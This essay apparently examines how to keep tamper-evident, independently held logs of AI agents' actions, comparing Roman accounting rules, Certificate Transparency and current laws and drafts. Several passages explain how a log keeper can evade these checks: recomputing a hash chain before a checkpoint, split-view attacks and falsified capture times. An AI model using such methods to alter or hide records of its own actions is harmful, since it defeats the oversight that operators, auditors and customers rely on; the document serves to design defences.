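Current systems for AI agents combine these parts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that intercepts and records each of an agent's tool calls. An entry covers what the agent proposed to do, which rules the system checked, whether a human approved, what actually ran and what changed. It also identifies the documents the agent drew on, the versions of the software involved and any other agent that delegated the task.

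The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and gathers every hundred into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the root of each new tree together with the result for the previous batch, so the batches also form a chain and deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap. As a checkpoint, it posts the 32-byte result, but never the contents of the entries, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The operator can encrypt each entry under a separate key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries.

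All this adds very little overhead. In the main test, the median time per entry was 20 microseconds for ordinary logging and 48 for the full system. The paper describes the 48 as what the system adds, but measured against its own baseline, the increase is nearer 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry, partly because the entries held more detail. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder stopped to prepare and sign a checkpoint. Even that delay is short for a program that spends most of its time waiting for websites and language models.

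These timings come mainly from simulated workloads on one computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 actions from a real coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to each. For 100,000 entries, they project blockchain fees of $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network that runs on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate.

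They also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places to see what each layer would catch. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the very end, where no later entry depended on the altered one. These results overstate the protection, because the test edits left the later fingerprints as they were, like a forger who changes 25 to 24 without recomputing the fingerprints that follow.

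Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forgeries of the kind a patient forger would make, each a second, internally consistent history that branched off from the first. The hash chain alone exposed none of them, and adding the Merkle trees made no difference. With the checkpoints on the blockchain, the system exposed all ten. An outside checkpoint is therefore essential for a log whose keeper may be the culprit, and if a vendor offers a hash chain without one, it protects mainly against careless or ill-informed forgers.

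### The window before deposit

A checkpoint fixes only the entries made before it. The keeper can still rewrite any later entries, recompute the chain and, at the next deadline, hand over a log that shows no sign of the changes.

Cicero deposited his accounts once, at the end of a year in Cilicia. Until then, he and his staff could change an entry from any month, and nobody in Laodicea or Apamea had an earlier copy to compare. His treatment of the Valerius debt shows that he could still make decisions about entries while his staff prepared the accounts. The three-day sealing rule in Flaccus's trial left a similar gap. On Greenidge's reading, the three days began only when the time for collecting evidence ran out, so a prosecutor who obtained a document early could hold it for much longer before the judges sealed it.

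The same calculation applies to an agent. If it takes 50 actions a minute and its operator deposits a checkpoint of the log with an outside custodian every hour, the records of up to 50 × 60 = 3,000 actions can be altered just before each deposit. If the agent worked day and night and the operator followed Cicero's timetable of one deposit a year, the figure would reach 26 million.

A program can also rewrite a log far faster than a Roman scribe could rewrite accounts. At the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, it could recompute an hour's chain of 3,000 entries in about 0.14 seconds. A short interval between seals therefore won't by itself stop someone who has prepared the forgery in advance, but it forces him to decide what to hide sooner, before a customer has complained or an investigator has asked a question.

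Frequent checkpoints are affordable. On the projected prices for the cheaper network, each costs about a quarter of a cent. For an agent taking 50 actions a minute, that gives:

| Checkpoint | Most actions open to change | Checkpoints a day | Fees a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 3,000 | 24 | $0.06 |
| Every 100 actions (2 minutes) | 100 | 720 | $1.65 |
| Every 10 actions (12 seconds) | 10 | 7,200 | $16.52 |

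In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey found another way to shorten the time in which entries can be forged, for a machine that outsiders might break into. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a calculation nobody can reverse, and then destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over at three o'clock finds only the current key, which he can't use to forge entries from two o'clock, even if the machine has sent out no checkpoint in between.

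This method protects against an intruder but not against the log's operator. An operator who wanted from the start to be able to rewrite the log could save a copy of the first key and derive all the others from it. The method also does not help with entries written after a break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system, which can protect the history from before an attacker took control but cannot guarantee that the entries he writes afterwards are truthful.

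The operator may also fail to keep to the checkpoint interval. If the blockchain is unreachable, the agent keeps working, and unprotected actions accumulate until the connection returns. An operator could also deliberately withhold a checkpoint and blame the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an outsider watch for missing checkpoints. That person also needs the power to act when one is late. In Flaccus's trial, the law allowed three days for the documents, but they took thirty, and by Cicero's own account the court still sealed them.

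## Why several copies, and when they fail

A checkpoint shows whether a record has changed, but it cannot replace a record that has disappeared. With several copies, one may survive if another is lost. Comparing copies also exposes alterations, and having several makes it harder for the supervised party to show different versions to different people. Copies that serve one of these purposes well can still fail at another.

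### Cato's two books

In 58 BC, the year after Caesar's law, the tribune Clodius had Cato the Younger sent to Cyprus to take over the kingdom and sell the king's property. According to Plutarch (*Life of Cato the Younger* 38), Cato raised nearly 7,000 talents of silver and feared losing it on the long voyage home. He packed it in chests that held a little over two talents each, which works out to more than 3,000 chests. He tied a long rope with a large piece of cork to each chest, to mark the spot if the ship sank. Almost all the silver arrived.

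Cato also had his accounts carefully written out in two books, and lost both. His freedman Philargyrus took one and lost it when his ship capsized after leaving Cenchreae, a port of Corinth. Cato carried the other as far as Corcyra (Corfu), where he pitched his tent in the market-place. The night was so cold that the sailors lit many fires. The tents caught fire, and the book disappeared.

Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 39.23*, mentions only a shipwreck, which he says destroyed nearly all the documents. Both men wrote more than a century after the event, and it is uncertain whether the fire happened, but they agree that Cato came home without proper accounts. Dio adds that Clodius, by then Cato's enemy, demanded to see the accounts. Clodius could not prove any wrongdoing and hoped to benefit from their loss.

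Plutarch writes that the king's stewards were ready to silence Cato's accusers, but Cato was still annoyed at losing the books, because he had wanted them as an example of exactness for others. The stewards' support helped, but they had apparently travelled with Cato, so an enemy could have said they depended on him.

Cato sensibly carried one book himself and gave the other to his freedman, but both were still exposed to the ordinary dangers of a journey. Neither writer mentions a copy left on Cyprus. Caesar's rule may not have bound Cato, who was winding up a kingdom rather than governing an established province. A governor who followed the rule left copies in two cities before he sailed, so if the treasury's copy sank, clerks could make another from those.

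### Independent and shared causes of loss

Suppose each of three copies of a record has a 10% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, meaning that losing one copy doesn't change the chance of losing another, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If there is also a 5% chance that a single event, such as a war, destroys every copy at once, the chance of losing everything becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

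| Copies | Chance of losing all, independent causes only | Chance of losing all, with the 5% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When one event can destroy all three copies, adding more copies within its reach gives almost no extra protection. Moving one of the existing copies out of its reach would help far more. Cicero left copies of his accounts in Laodicea and Apamea, both in Phrygia, so one invasion could have reached both, but the treasury's copy was across the sea in Rome.

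Cato's case belongs partly in each column. The shipwreck and the fire were separate accidents that each destroyed one book, but sending both books on the same kind of journey raised the chance of losing each.

### When copies disagree

If the copy of Cicero's accounts in Laodicea had listed the Valerius debt as 1.9 million sesterces and the treasury's copy had listed it as 3 million, anyone who compared them would have known that something was wrong, because the law required identical texts. But they wouldn't have known which figure was the original, or whether the difference came from forgery or a clerk's mistake.

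The copy in Apamea would help him decide. If it also gave 1.9 million, he would have good reason to suspect the treasury's copy, since the alternative is that someone made the same change in two cities. This inference depends on the two provincial copies being independent. If both came from one faulty draft, or one man had bribed both cities, their agreement would be weak evidence against the treasury's copy.

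The rule that the copies match word for word made comparing them a much stricter check, because any difference in wording was a breach that the governor or the keepers of the copies had to explain.

If someone outside the system holds a checkpoint of a digital log, an auditor doesn't need a majority vote among the copies. The auditor can trust the copy that matches the checkpoint, even if ten others differ from it.

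### Showing different people different records

The same rule forbade a governor from giving the treasury one set of accounts and the two cities another. But to catch a governor who did this, someone had to see both versions, which were several weeks' travel apart.

A company can do the same with an agent's log. The firm whose agent chases late payments could keep two logs, one for a customer, in which invoice 25 never went out, and one for its auditor, in which it did. It could sign checkpoints for both logs and keep extending them. Whenever the customer or the auditor checked a new checkpoint against their last one, they would find that the firm had only added entries. This is called a split-view attack. Tulpa's *Witness Service*, the documentation of a project for communication between agents, warns that a malicious agent could do this with two hash chains, showing each party a different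 history.

If the customer and the auditor compare checkpoints, they catch the firm at once. Two signed checkpoints for the same number of entries but with different roots prove that the firm kept two histories. If one checkpoint covers more entries, they can ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the firm cannot produce. But they may never compare checkpoints, because the customer may not know that the auditor exists.

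A witness is a party that makes this comparison on everyone's behalf. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness countersigns each new checkpoint from the log only after verifying that it extends every checkpoint the witness signed before. The witness doesn't look at the entries, so it can't vouch that they are true.

One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Preventing a split view requires several, because the firm could otherwise take each of its histories to a different witness. Suppose there are three witnesses, and the customer and the auditor each require signatures from two. To show them different histories, the firm would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

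One corrupt witness would defeat that arrangement. With four witnesses and three required signatures, the firm needs six signatures to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, so at least two witnesses must sign both. In general, if readers require *N* signatures from *M* witnesses, the firm has to corrupt at least 2*N* − *M* of them. Raising *N* makes fraud harder but the log easier to interrupt, since readers will stop accepting new checkpoints once more than *M* − *N* witnesses are offline.

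Counting witnesses this way assumes they are independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices with trusted custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network. A flaw in the network's design could affect all 15 devices. The team says the network needs more independent organisations behind it.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system of this kind protects websites. When a browser connects to a site, the site sends a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's cryptographic key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and almost any authority can issue one for almost any site, so an attacker who deceives or corrupts a single authority can impersonate a bank's website.

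Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. The authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to include it, traditionally within 24 hours. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and major browsers reject certificates with too few. Outsiders called monitors download the entries, check them against the log's checkpoints and alert site owners to certificates they never requested. According to Andrew Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), browsers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities as a result.

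A checkpoint that Cloudflare (2026) published in April covers all 3,061,461,920 entries in a certificate log with one 32-byte root. Proving that a particular certificate is in the log takes at most 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

### A log with two histories

On 4 November 2020 a Chinese log called Trust Asia 2021 published two checkpoints that could not both be true. Ayer (2020) reported the problem the same day in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* ("signed tree heads", the system's name for checkpoints). One checkpoint covered 228,935 entries and the other, signed about two hours later, covered 455,962, but no valid proof connected them. Ayer runs a monitor and had already downloaded the entries, so he could also calculate that the root for the first 228,935 should have been different from the one published.

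Another observer, Kurt Roeckx, then searched his collection of old checkpoints. He found that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, and that the stray checkpoint had appeared within a second of a normal one covering 454,600 entries.

It turned out to be an accident. TrustAsia's engineers had cloned the live system for stress tests and later connected a test machine to the live system by mistake. Some new certificates went into the clone's database, so the log split into two histories, and the operator's key signed checkpoints for both. Nobody could repair the split because the contradictory checkpoints were already public. Chrome retired the two affected logs.

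A deliberate split view would have produced the same evidence, so the case shows that comparing checkpoints can detect one. But it was an easy test, because the stray checkpoint reached people who collect checkpoints, and an attacker would try to show it only to his victim.

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) criticises Certificate Transparency for still having no mechanism to ensure that a log shows everyone the same history. Researchers have proposed ways for users to exchange checkpoints, but none has been standardised or deployed. In the *CTng* design, monitors pass what they receive to one another and jointly sign the result. The design tolerates *f* corrupt monitors if there are at least 2*f* + 1 in total, so tolerating one corrupt monitor requires at least three monitors.

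The existing system has some protection. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks of each log's consistency, with engineers on rotation to investigate problems. These checks cover only what a log's operator shows to Google. But an attacker also has to give the victim's browser the log's signed promise, and Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team argued in 2015 that nobody can be sure such a promise will stay secret. Chrome audits a small share of the promises it encounters. This makes a large attack risky, but an attack on one person could easily fall outside the sample.

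### Which logs count as independent

A certificate with promises from several logs can still work if one of them fails. In June 2021 a single flipped bit, probably due to faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, ruined Yeti 2022, a log with more than 65 million entries. Ayer's monitor detected that the log's root no longer matched its entries. Websites kept working because their certificates also had promises from other logs.

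Independence has been much harder to define. Chrome's early rules required logs that shared neither infrastructure nor administrators. Sleevi (2015), in *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update*, wanted to drop this rule because nobody could say whether two logs were independent if they shared a cloud host, internet provider, legal jurisdiction or hardware vendor. He asked whether a log run by the spouses of another log's operators would count as independent. His proposal still required at least one promise from a Google log. Sigbjørn Vik of Opera, a rival browser, objected that this gave one company too much power over the web.

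Chrome replaced the Google requirement in 2022. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. In both cases, the logs must have at least two distinct operators. Operators are distinct if they have separate entries in Chrome's list. This is easy to check, but it doesn't resolve most of Sleevi's examples.

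The record of failures suggests that copies should be kept with different operators. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Some affected several logs at once: a misconfigured machine at TrustAsia ruined two, a slow database recovery in 2023 took three offline for weeks, and an overload in 2025 took down two for days. A certificate that relied only on the two damaged TrustAsia logs would have lost both of its promises.

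Logs run by different operators can still fail together if they use the same software. When Chrome began to accept logs of a new design, it required every certificate to also have a promise from at least one log of the old design. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that the new programs were relatively untested and several might fail together. Bugs in one of them, TesseraCT, later showed that this worry was reasonable. In September 2025 IPng, a small Swiss operator, retired one of its logs after a TesseraCT bug put wrong data into the tree. Three months later, van Pelt (2025), in *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs*, reported another defect that affected logs on every type of storage the program supported. It only made the logs grow too large, but a worse bug could have been just as widespread. By then Chrome was proposing to drop the old-design requirement, which no longer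 appears in its policy.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The new design exists mainly because the old one was expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying nearly a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its old logs, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Each six-month section held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. The new logs store the tree as fixed files that any web server can serve. Feisty Duck puts the running cost of the first new log, Tuscolo, at about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to stop accepting entries in November 2025 and to close in February 2026.

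The new logs still fail sometimes. In August 2026 a surge of submissions overloaded one of Tuscolo's sections for half an hour. The section rejected most new certificates, but Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reports that it lost none it had accepted. Rejecting certificates is much safer than issuing a promise to include one and then leaving it out, which Ayer counts as the most common failure.

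Chrome is preparing a successor in which a certificate authority keeps a public log of everything it issues. Under the plan in *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026), the browser will require a signature from the authority and another from a mirror, a copy of the log that a different organisation runs. Since few organisations have had any incentive to run logs, Chrome expects the authorities to mirror one another at first. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that testing between different companies' systems is under way and that the new certificates should be available very early in 2027.

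This is closer to Caesar's rule than the present system is. The supervised party will keep the record and an outsider will hold a full copy, but Chrome will require only one outside copy, whereas Caesar required three.

### Putting agent records in several logs

Some projects want to apply these methods to agents. Tulpa offers a witness that receives hashes and some details of each event but never the content of messages. Tulpa runs the witness itself, so users still depend on a single organisation. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes keeping event logs for agents and having witnesses countersign the logs.

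In Figuera's scheme, the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call and publishes it in a public log, where the agent's owner can look it up. The log's operator can prove that a given receipt is in the log, but not that it has returned every receipt the owner asked for. If there are twenty and it returns ten, all ten will pass every check. Figuera considers having the service also send each receipt to other independent logs. If the owner searches all of them, a receipt stays hidden only if every operator hides it.

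The extra receipts take little time to produce. Each one names the log that holds it, and the owner checks that the name matches the log, so the service has to prepare a separate version for each log. This took Figuera's program about 0.45 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.

Storage adds up faster. A receipt takes 467 bytes, however large the action was. An agent that takes 50 actions a minute, day and night, would produce about 12 gigabytes of receipts a year for one log and 37 for three. A thousand such agents would add about 6 terabytes to each log every six months, before any indexes or proofs. That is close to the size of the log sections that Let's Encrypt found expensive. The newer file-based logs should make storage much cheaper.

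Confidentiality is a bigger problem for agent logs than for certificates, which are meant to be public. Figuera encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, but outsiders can still see which service signed it and a code derived from the agent's authorisation. They could count how often the same authorisation was used with a particular service, and perhaps guess what the agent was doing. A second public log adds little to this harm, because it reveals the same facts to the same public. If a firm instead gives unencrypted copies to private custodians, each extra custodian increases the risk of a leak.

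A firm that worries only about alteration and split views can avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping the entries itself and sending checkpoints to several witnesses. To guard against a loss like Cato's, it also needs someone else to hold the full text.

Encryption also brings back a shared cause of loss, because the receipts can be read only with the owner's one private key. If the owner loses that key, the receipts become unreadable in every log, and Figuera's first version provides no way to recover the key.

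## Who keeps the records

A copy or checkpoint protects a record only if its custodian can refuse when the supervised party wants it changed or lost. Whether a custodian is independent enough to refuse depends partly on whether the supervised party can command, pay, punish or deceive it.

Payment can be a fee, a favour or the hope of future business, and punishment can be as mild as ending a contract. Deception works even on a custodian who is honest, unpaid and afraid of nobody, because a clerk who can't tell a forged document from a real one will file the forgery in good faith and guard it for years.

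### The cities of the province

Laodicea and Apamea did badly on all four questions while Cicero governed them. He was their judge and auditor, and he could grant or withhold favours. City officials had not seen most of the transactions in his accounts and could hardly have spotted a false one. He also seems to have picked the two cities himself. A governor who had robbed one town and favoured another could have left his accounts with the favourite if it counted as a chief city.

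A governor deposited his accounts in two cities as he was leaving, so his authority over the custodians soon ended. The cities also had a reason to keep the accounts safe that a neutral archivist lacks, since he might have robbed them or their neighbours, and the accounts could help them recover the money in the extortion court. The hope of recovering money might also have tempted a city to alter its copy against him, but the copies in the other city and in Rome would then have protected him.

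A former governor could still help or hurt a provincial city after he left, because he usually returned to a seat in the Senate and his successor might be a friend. A city could also be divided. Acmonia supplied both a hostile witness and a friendly testimonial in Flaccus's trial. Cicero doesn't mention in his letter to Rufus who looked after his accounts in either city.

### Cato at the treasury

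A governor had no authority over the treasury in Rome, but its own staff could be dishonest. Cato the Younger became quaestor at the treasury in the mid-sixties BC, a few years before Caesar's law. Plutarch recounts (*Life of Cato the Younger* 16) that Cato prepared to deal with its expert clerks by reading the laws on the office and questioning men who had held it. He then expelled the chief clerk for a breach of trust over an inheritance and prosecuted another for fraud.

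The prosecution shows how hard it was to punish a clerk with friends. Lutatius Catulus, a censor (a senior magistrate who supervised public morals), defended the man and, when his arguments failed, begged for an acquittal. The jury was one vote short of acquitting, so Catulus sent for Marcus Lollius, a colleague of Cato's who had missed the trial because he was ill. Lollius arrived in a litter after the trial was over and cast the vote that acquitted the clerk. Cato still refused to employ the man or pay him.

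Clerks and quaestors could also use their control of the records to return favours. In *Life of Cato the Younger, 17*, Plutarch writes that earlier quaestors accepted false decrees of the senate from people they wished to please. Cato once doubted a decree that many people vouched for, and refused to file it until the consuls came and swore that it was valid. The consuls normally presided over the senate, so they should have known whether the decree was valid, and they would have had to perjure themselves to deceive him.

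Cato's colleagues resented him at first but came to find him useful because, according to Plutarch (*Life of Cato the Younger*, 18), they could tell anyone who pressed them for a favour that Cato would never consent. This protection depended on Cato being there. On his last day in office, after a crowd had escorted him home, he heard that influential men were pressing his colleague Marcellus to register a remission of money owed to the state. By the time Cato got back, Marcellus had given in. Cato asked for the tablets and erased the entry while Marcellus stood by and said nothing.

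Cato, a treasury official, deleted an entry from the public accounts on his own judgment, apparently without leaving a note. Plutarch tells this as a story about integrity, and the remission may well have been improper, but a worse quaestor could have deleted a debt in the same way. Caesar's provincial copies therefore guarded against the treasury as well as the governor. In a hash chain, Cato would have had to add a second entry cancelling the first, and a later reader could have seen both.

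Plutarch admired Cato and may have embellished the anecdotes. But other Romans made similar complaints, and *‘Aerarium’ i przechowywanie aktów prawnych* (Loska 2013), a study of how Rome stored its laws, collects several of them. In 187 BC the commander Marcus Fulvius accused a consul of secretly filing a decree passed with few senators present. Cicero accused Mark Antony of filing decrees that the senate had never passed. Both speakers were attacking enemies, but they expected their audiences to find the charge believable.

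Cicero complained more broadly in *On the Laws* (3.46) that the Romans had no proper custody of their laws, so the laws were whatever the magistrates' assistants wanted them to be, and people had to ask copyists for the text. The treasury that kept the accounts also kept the laws. Cicero wanted the censors to guard the laws, but Catulus's efforts for the clerk suggest that censors might not have been reliable guardians.

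The Romans had tried other remedies. The historian Livy reports that in 449 BC they began sending senate decrees to the temple of Ceres because consuls had been suppressing or falsifying them. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, so the date is doubtful. The plebeian aediles, officials of the common people who had good reason to distrust the consuls, kept the decrees there. But their independence did not make them careful. Loska recounts that Augustus took the decrees away from them and the tribunes in 10 BC because they had left the work to assistants and too many abuses had followed.

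A law of 62 BC, three years before Caesar's, required anyone who proposed a bill to leave a copy at the treasury, so that he could not change the text between announcing it and the vote. Loska thinks Cato probably had some part in drafting the law.

Cato also kept his own record of the treasury's accounts. After he left office, his slaves went to the treasury every day to copy its transactions. He also paid five talents for account books going back to Sulla's time, two and a half times what Sulla had paid for the killing of one outlawed man. Anyone who altered an old entry now risked a mismatch with books that the treasury did not control. But the slaves could copy only what the clerks had entered, and they answered to Cato, who could have altered his own set. The arrangement also depended on a rich man willing to pay for it.

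### Who could hold an agent's log

Operators hold most agent logs today because their harnesses write them. The table applies the four questions to operators and to outsiders who might hold a copy or a checkpoint.

| Holder | Can the operator command it? | Pay it? | Punish it? | Deceive it about what the agent did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | It already controls the record |
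| Model provider | No | Yes, as a customer | By taking its business elsewhere | Less easily about calls to its own model |
| Service the agent calls | No | Often, as a customer | By taking its business elsewhere | Less easily about its own transactions |
| Regulator | No | Not for favours, if the law works | Only through courts or politics | Yes |
| Commercial depository | No | Yes | By ending the contract | Yes |
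| Public log | No | Sometimes, through fees | Hardly | Yes |

Unlike the other outsiders, the model provider and the service take part in the agent's work and can keep their own records. But the provider is a poor judge of its own model, and when a company runs an agent on a model it built, the provider is also the operator.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes a depository in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It has no official standing and was due to expire on 15 October 2026. Under the draft, the operator signs a record of each significant action, such as a payment, a contract or a credit decision. An "Evidence Custodian" checks that the record follows on from the previous one, stores it where nobody can delete it and returns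 a signed receipt.

Emirdag requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Under the draft, the guarantees are void if the same organisation is both operator and custodian. Emirdag also accepts that an operator and a custodian who conspire can invent or suppress records, and that nobody relying on that custodian's receipts alone would notice.

An operator can deceive this custodian more easily than corrupt it. The custodian must reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture, but the operator's own software supplies the capture time. An operator who spent an hour rewriting a record could give it a later capture time.

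### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs, but they do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain regulated products under Annex I. The rules would cover an agent that decides who gets a loan, but probably not one that chases late payments.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. *Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. *Article 26*, also in the Commission's edition, puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that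 use the systems. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period.

None of the three articles requires an outside custodian, and Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. If the provider and deployer are separate companies, each may hold logs, which an investigator could then compare. If one company is both, it can comply with every rule on logs while holding the only copy.

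Six months is also short by Roman standards, since Flaccus was tried at least seven months after he left Asia. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted all of them by then.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these articles without changing their wording. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. The three articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. They will not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For Annex I products, the Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 where other product law protects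 people equally well.

The amendment does give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over some logs. The Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter the premises of the companies it supervises, copy their records, seal books and records during an inspection, and order the companies to retain data. As in Flaccus's trial, however, a seal can't reveal changes made before it was applied. Companies that refuse an inspection the Office has formally ordered risk daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

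### Standards and the Singapore Consensus

Technical standards could require more than the law does. The IETF has a draft called AIMS (AI Identity Management System), mainly about how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the draft began as a personal proposal to combine existing identity standards instead of inventing new ones. An IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026. Zhao quotes its rule that "audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The rule binds only people who choose to implement the draft.

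AIMS also lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. A record for the payment-chasing agent could satisfy the list by showing a request to send an email without showing the recipient.

Two standards deal with logging directly. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval on 29 September. Zhao could read neither text, so it is unclear whether they call for an outside custodian. This matters because companies that follow a standard the EU has endorsed for this purpose can presume they meet the corresponding part of the Act. The EU cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

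The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, shows what a broad group of specialists could agree on. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it after a conference in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability: authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Developers should build logs that cover the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected, and deployers should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident.

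This makes the organisation that may need watching responsible for protecting the record. Bengio and colleagues come closer to outside custody when they recommend audit interfaces for users and cite an OpenAI proposal to give each user a ledger of the agent's actions. A customer could then save his own copy of the ledger every day, as Cato's slaves copied the treasury's records. If he could only view it on the operator's website, he would have to trust the operator not to alter it. Under another principle, monitoring should run independently of the agent, but the agent's developer may build the monitor.

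### What American brokers have to do

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The SEC once required these firms to involve an outsider in their record-keeping, but later made this optional. Emirdag cites the rule's retention periods of six years for some records and three for others. The minimum in the EU's AI Act is six months.

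From 1997 the rule let firms keep these records electronically if they used storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. A firm that did so also had to appoint an outsider, called a designated third party, who could access its systems and download the records. The third party promised the regulator in writing to hand over the records if the firm did not.

The third party had access to the records but did not have to hold a copy. He was useful if a firm refused to cooperate or collapsed, and the unalterable storage guarded against falsification. Neither safeguard would have revealed a trade that the firm had never recorded. The firm chose and paid the third party, so he was not fully independent, but his written promise also made him answerable to the regulator.

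In October 2022 the SEC relaxed both requirements. Firms may now use ordinary storage if the system records when each change or deletion was made and by whom, and allows the original to be re-created. They may also appoint one of their own senior executives in place of the third party. Industry groups had argued that giving an outsider standing access to firms' systems was expensive and created a security risk.

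An executive fails both the question about command and the one about pay, though he has more to lose personally if the records disappear. The change weakens any claim that experienced regulators eventually insist on outsiders. But brokers' customers, trading partners and exchanges have records of the same trades, so investigators depend less on a broker's own files than they would on an agent's log.

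### Secrecy, cost and theft

Confidentiality is the most serious objection to outside custody. An agent's log may contain customers' names, contracts, medical details and passwords, and a firm may have promised not to share them. One reply is to give the custodian only hashes of the records. Emirdag's draft does something similar for sensitive fields. The operator replaces the value with a hash before signing the record, so that someone who later sees the original can check it against the hash.

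A plain hash hides a short value badly. If the value is a nine-digit customer number, there are only a billion possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second will find the right one within about 17 minutes. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number before hashing, but then someone must keep that number safe. Emirdag warns that even when every value is hidden, the custodian can see how often an agent acts and when.

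Privacy law may also require a firm to delete personal data that its custodian has promised never to delete. Emirdag leaves this problem to the custodian. One solution is to encrypt each entry under its own key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The entry's fingerprint still fits the chain, but nobody can read the entry.

Storage is cheap. If an agent takes 50 actions a minute and each entry keeps 20 kilobytes of text, six months of logs come to about 260 gigabytes and six years to about 3.2 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the shorter period would cost roughly $5 a month and the longer $63. Lawyers, security checks and staff to answer requests would cost far more, and that expense would be hardest on small firms. A small firm could reasonably send out checkpoints for everything and full copies only of payments, contracts and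 other actions that could do serious damage.

The operator is the obvious one to pay the custodian, but a custodian that embarrasses its customers may lose them. The operator can, however, pay a custodian that someone else chooses. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must assign certain mandatory tests of high-risk AI systems to approved testing bodies, and the provider pays their fees directly. A regulator could assign log custodians in the same way, much as the Romans assigned quaestors to governors by lot. Long fixed terms would also help, because the operator couldn't cancel the contract, which is its easiest way to punish a custodian.

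A depository that served thousands of firms would also attract thieves. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are targets because they can contain sensitive inputs and the details of tool calls. A custodian that holds only fingerprints of the logs has little worth stealing but can't serve as a backup. A firm can get most of both benefits by giving one custodian an encrypted copy and another the key. A thief, or an operator who wanted to read what the custodians held, would then have to get past both. However, the firm would lose its backup if either custodian failed.

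## When the supervised party writes the record

Cicero's own scribe and a relative of his quaestor drew up his accounts. Similarly, the harness writes most AI agents' logs. If a record is false or incomplete when it is written, seals, copies and custodians preserve it just as well as an accurate one.

### Accounts that balance

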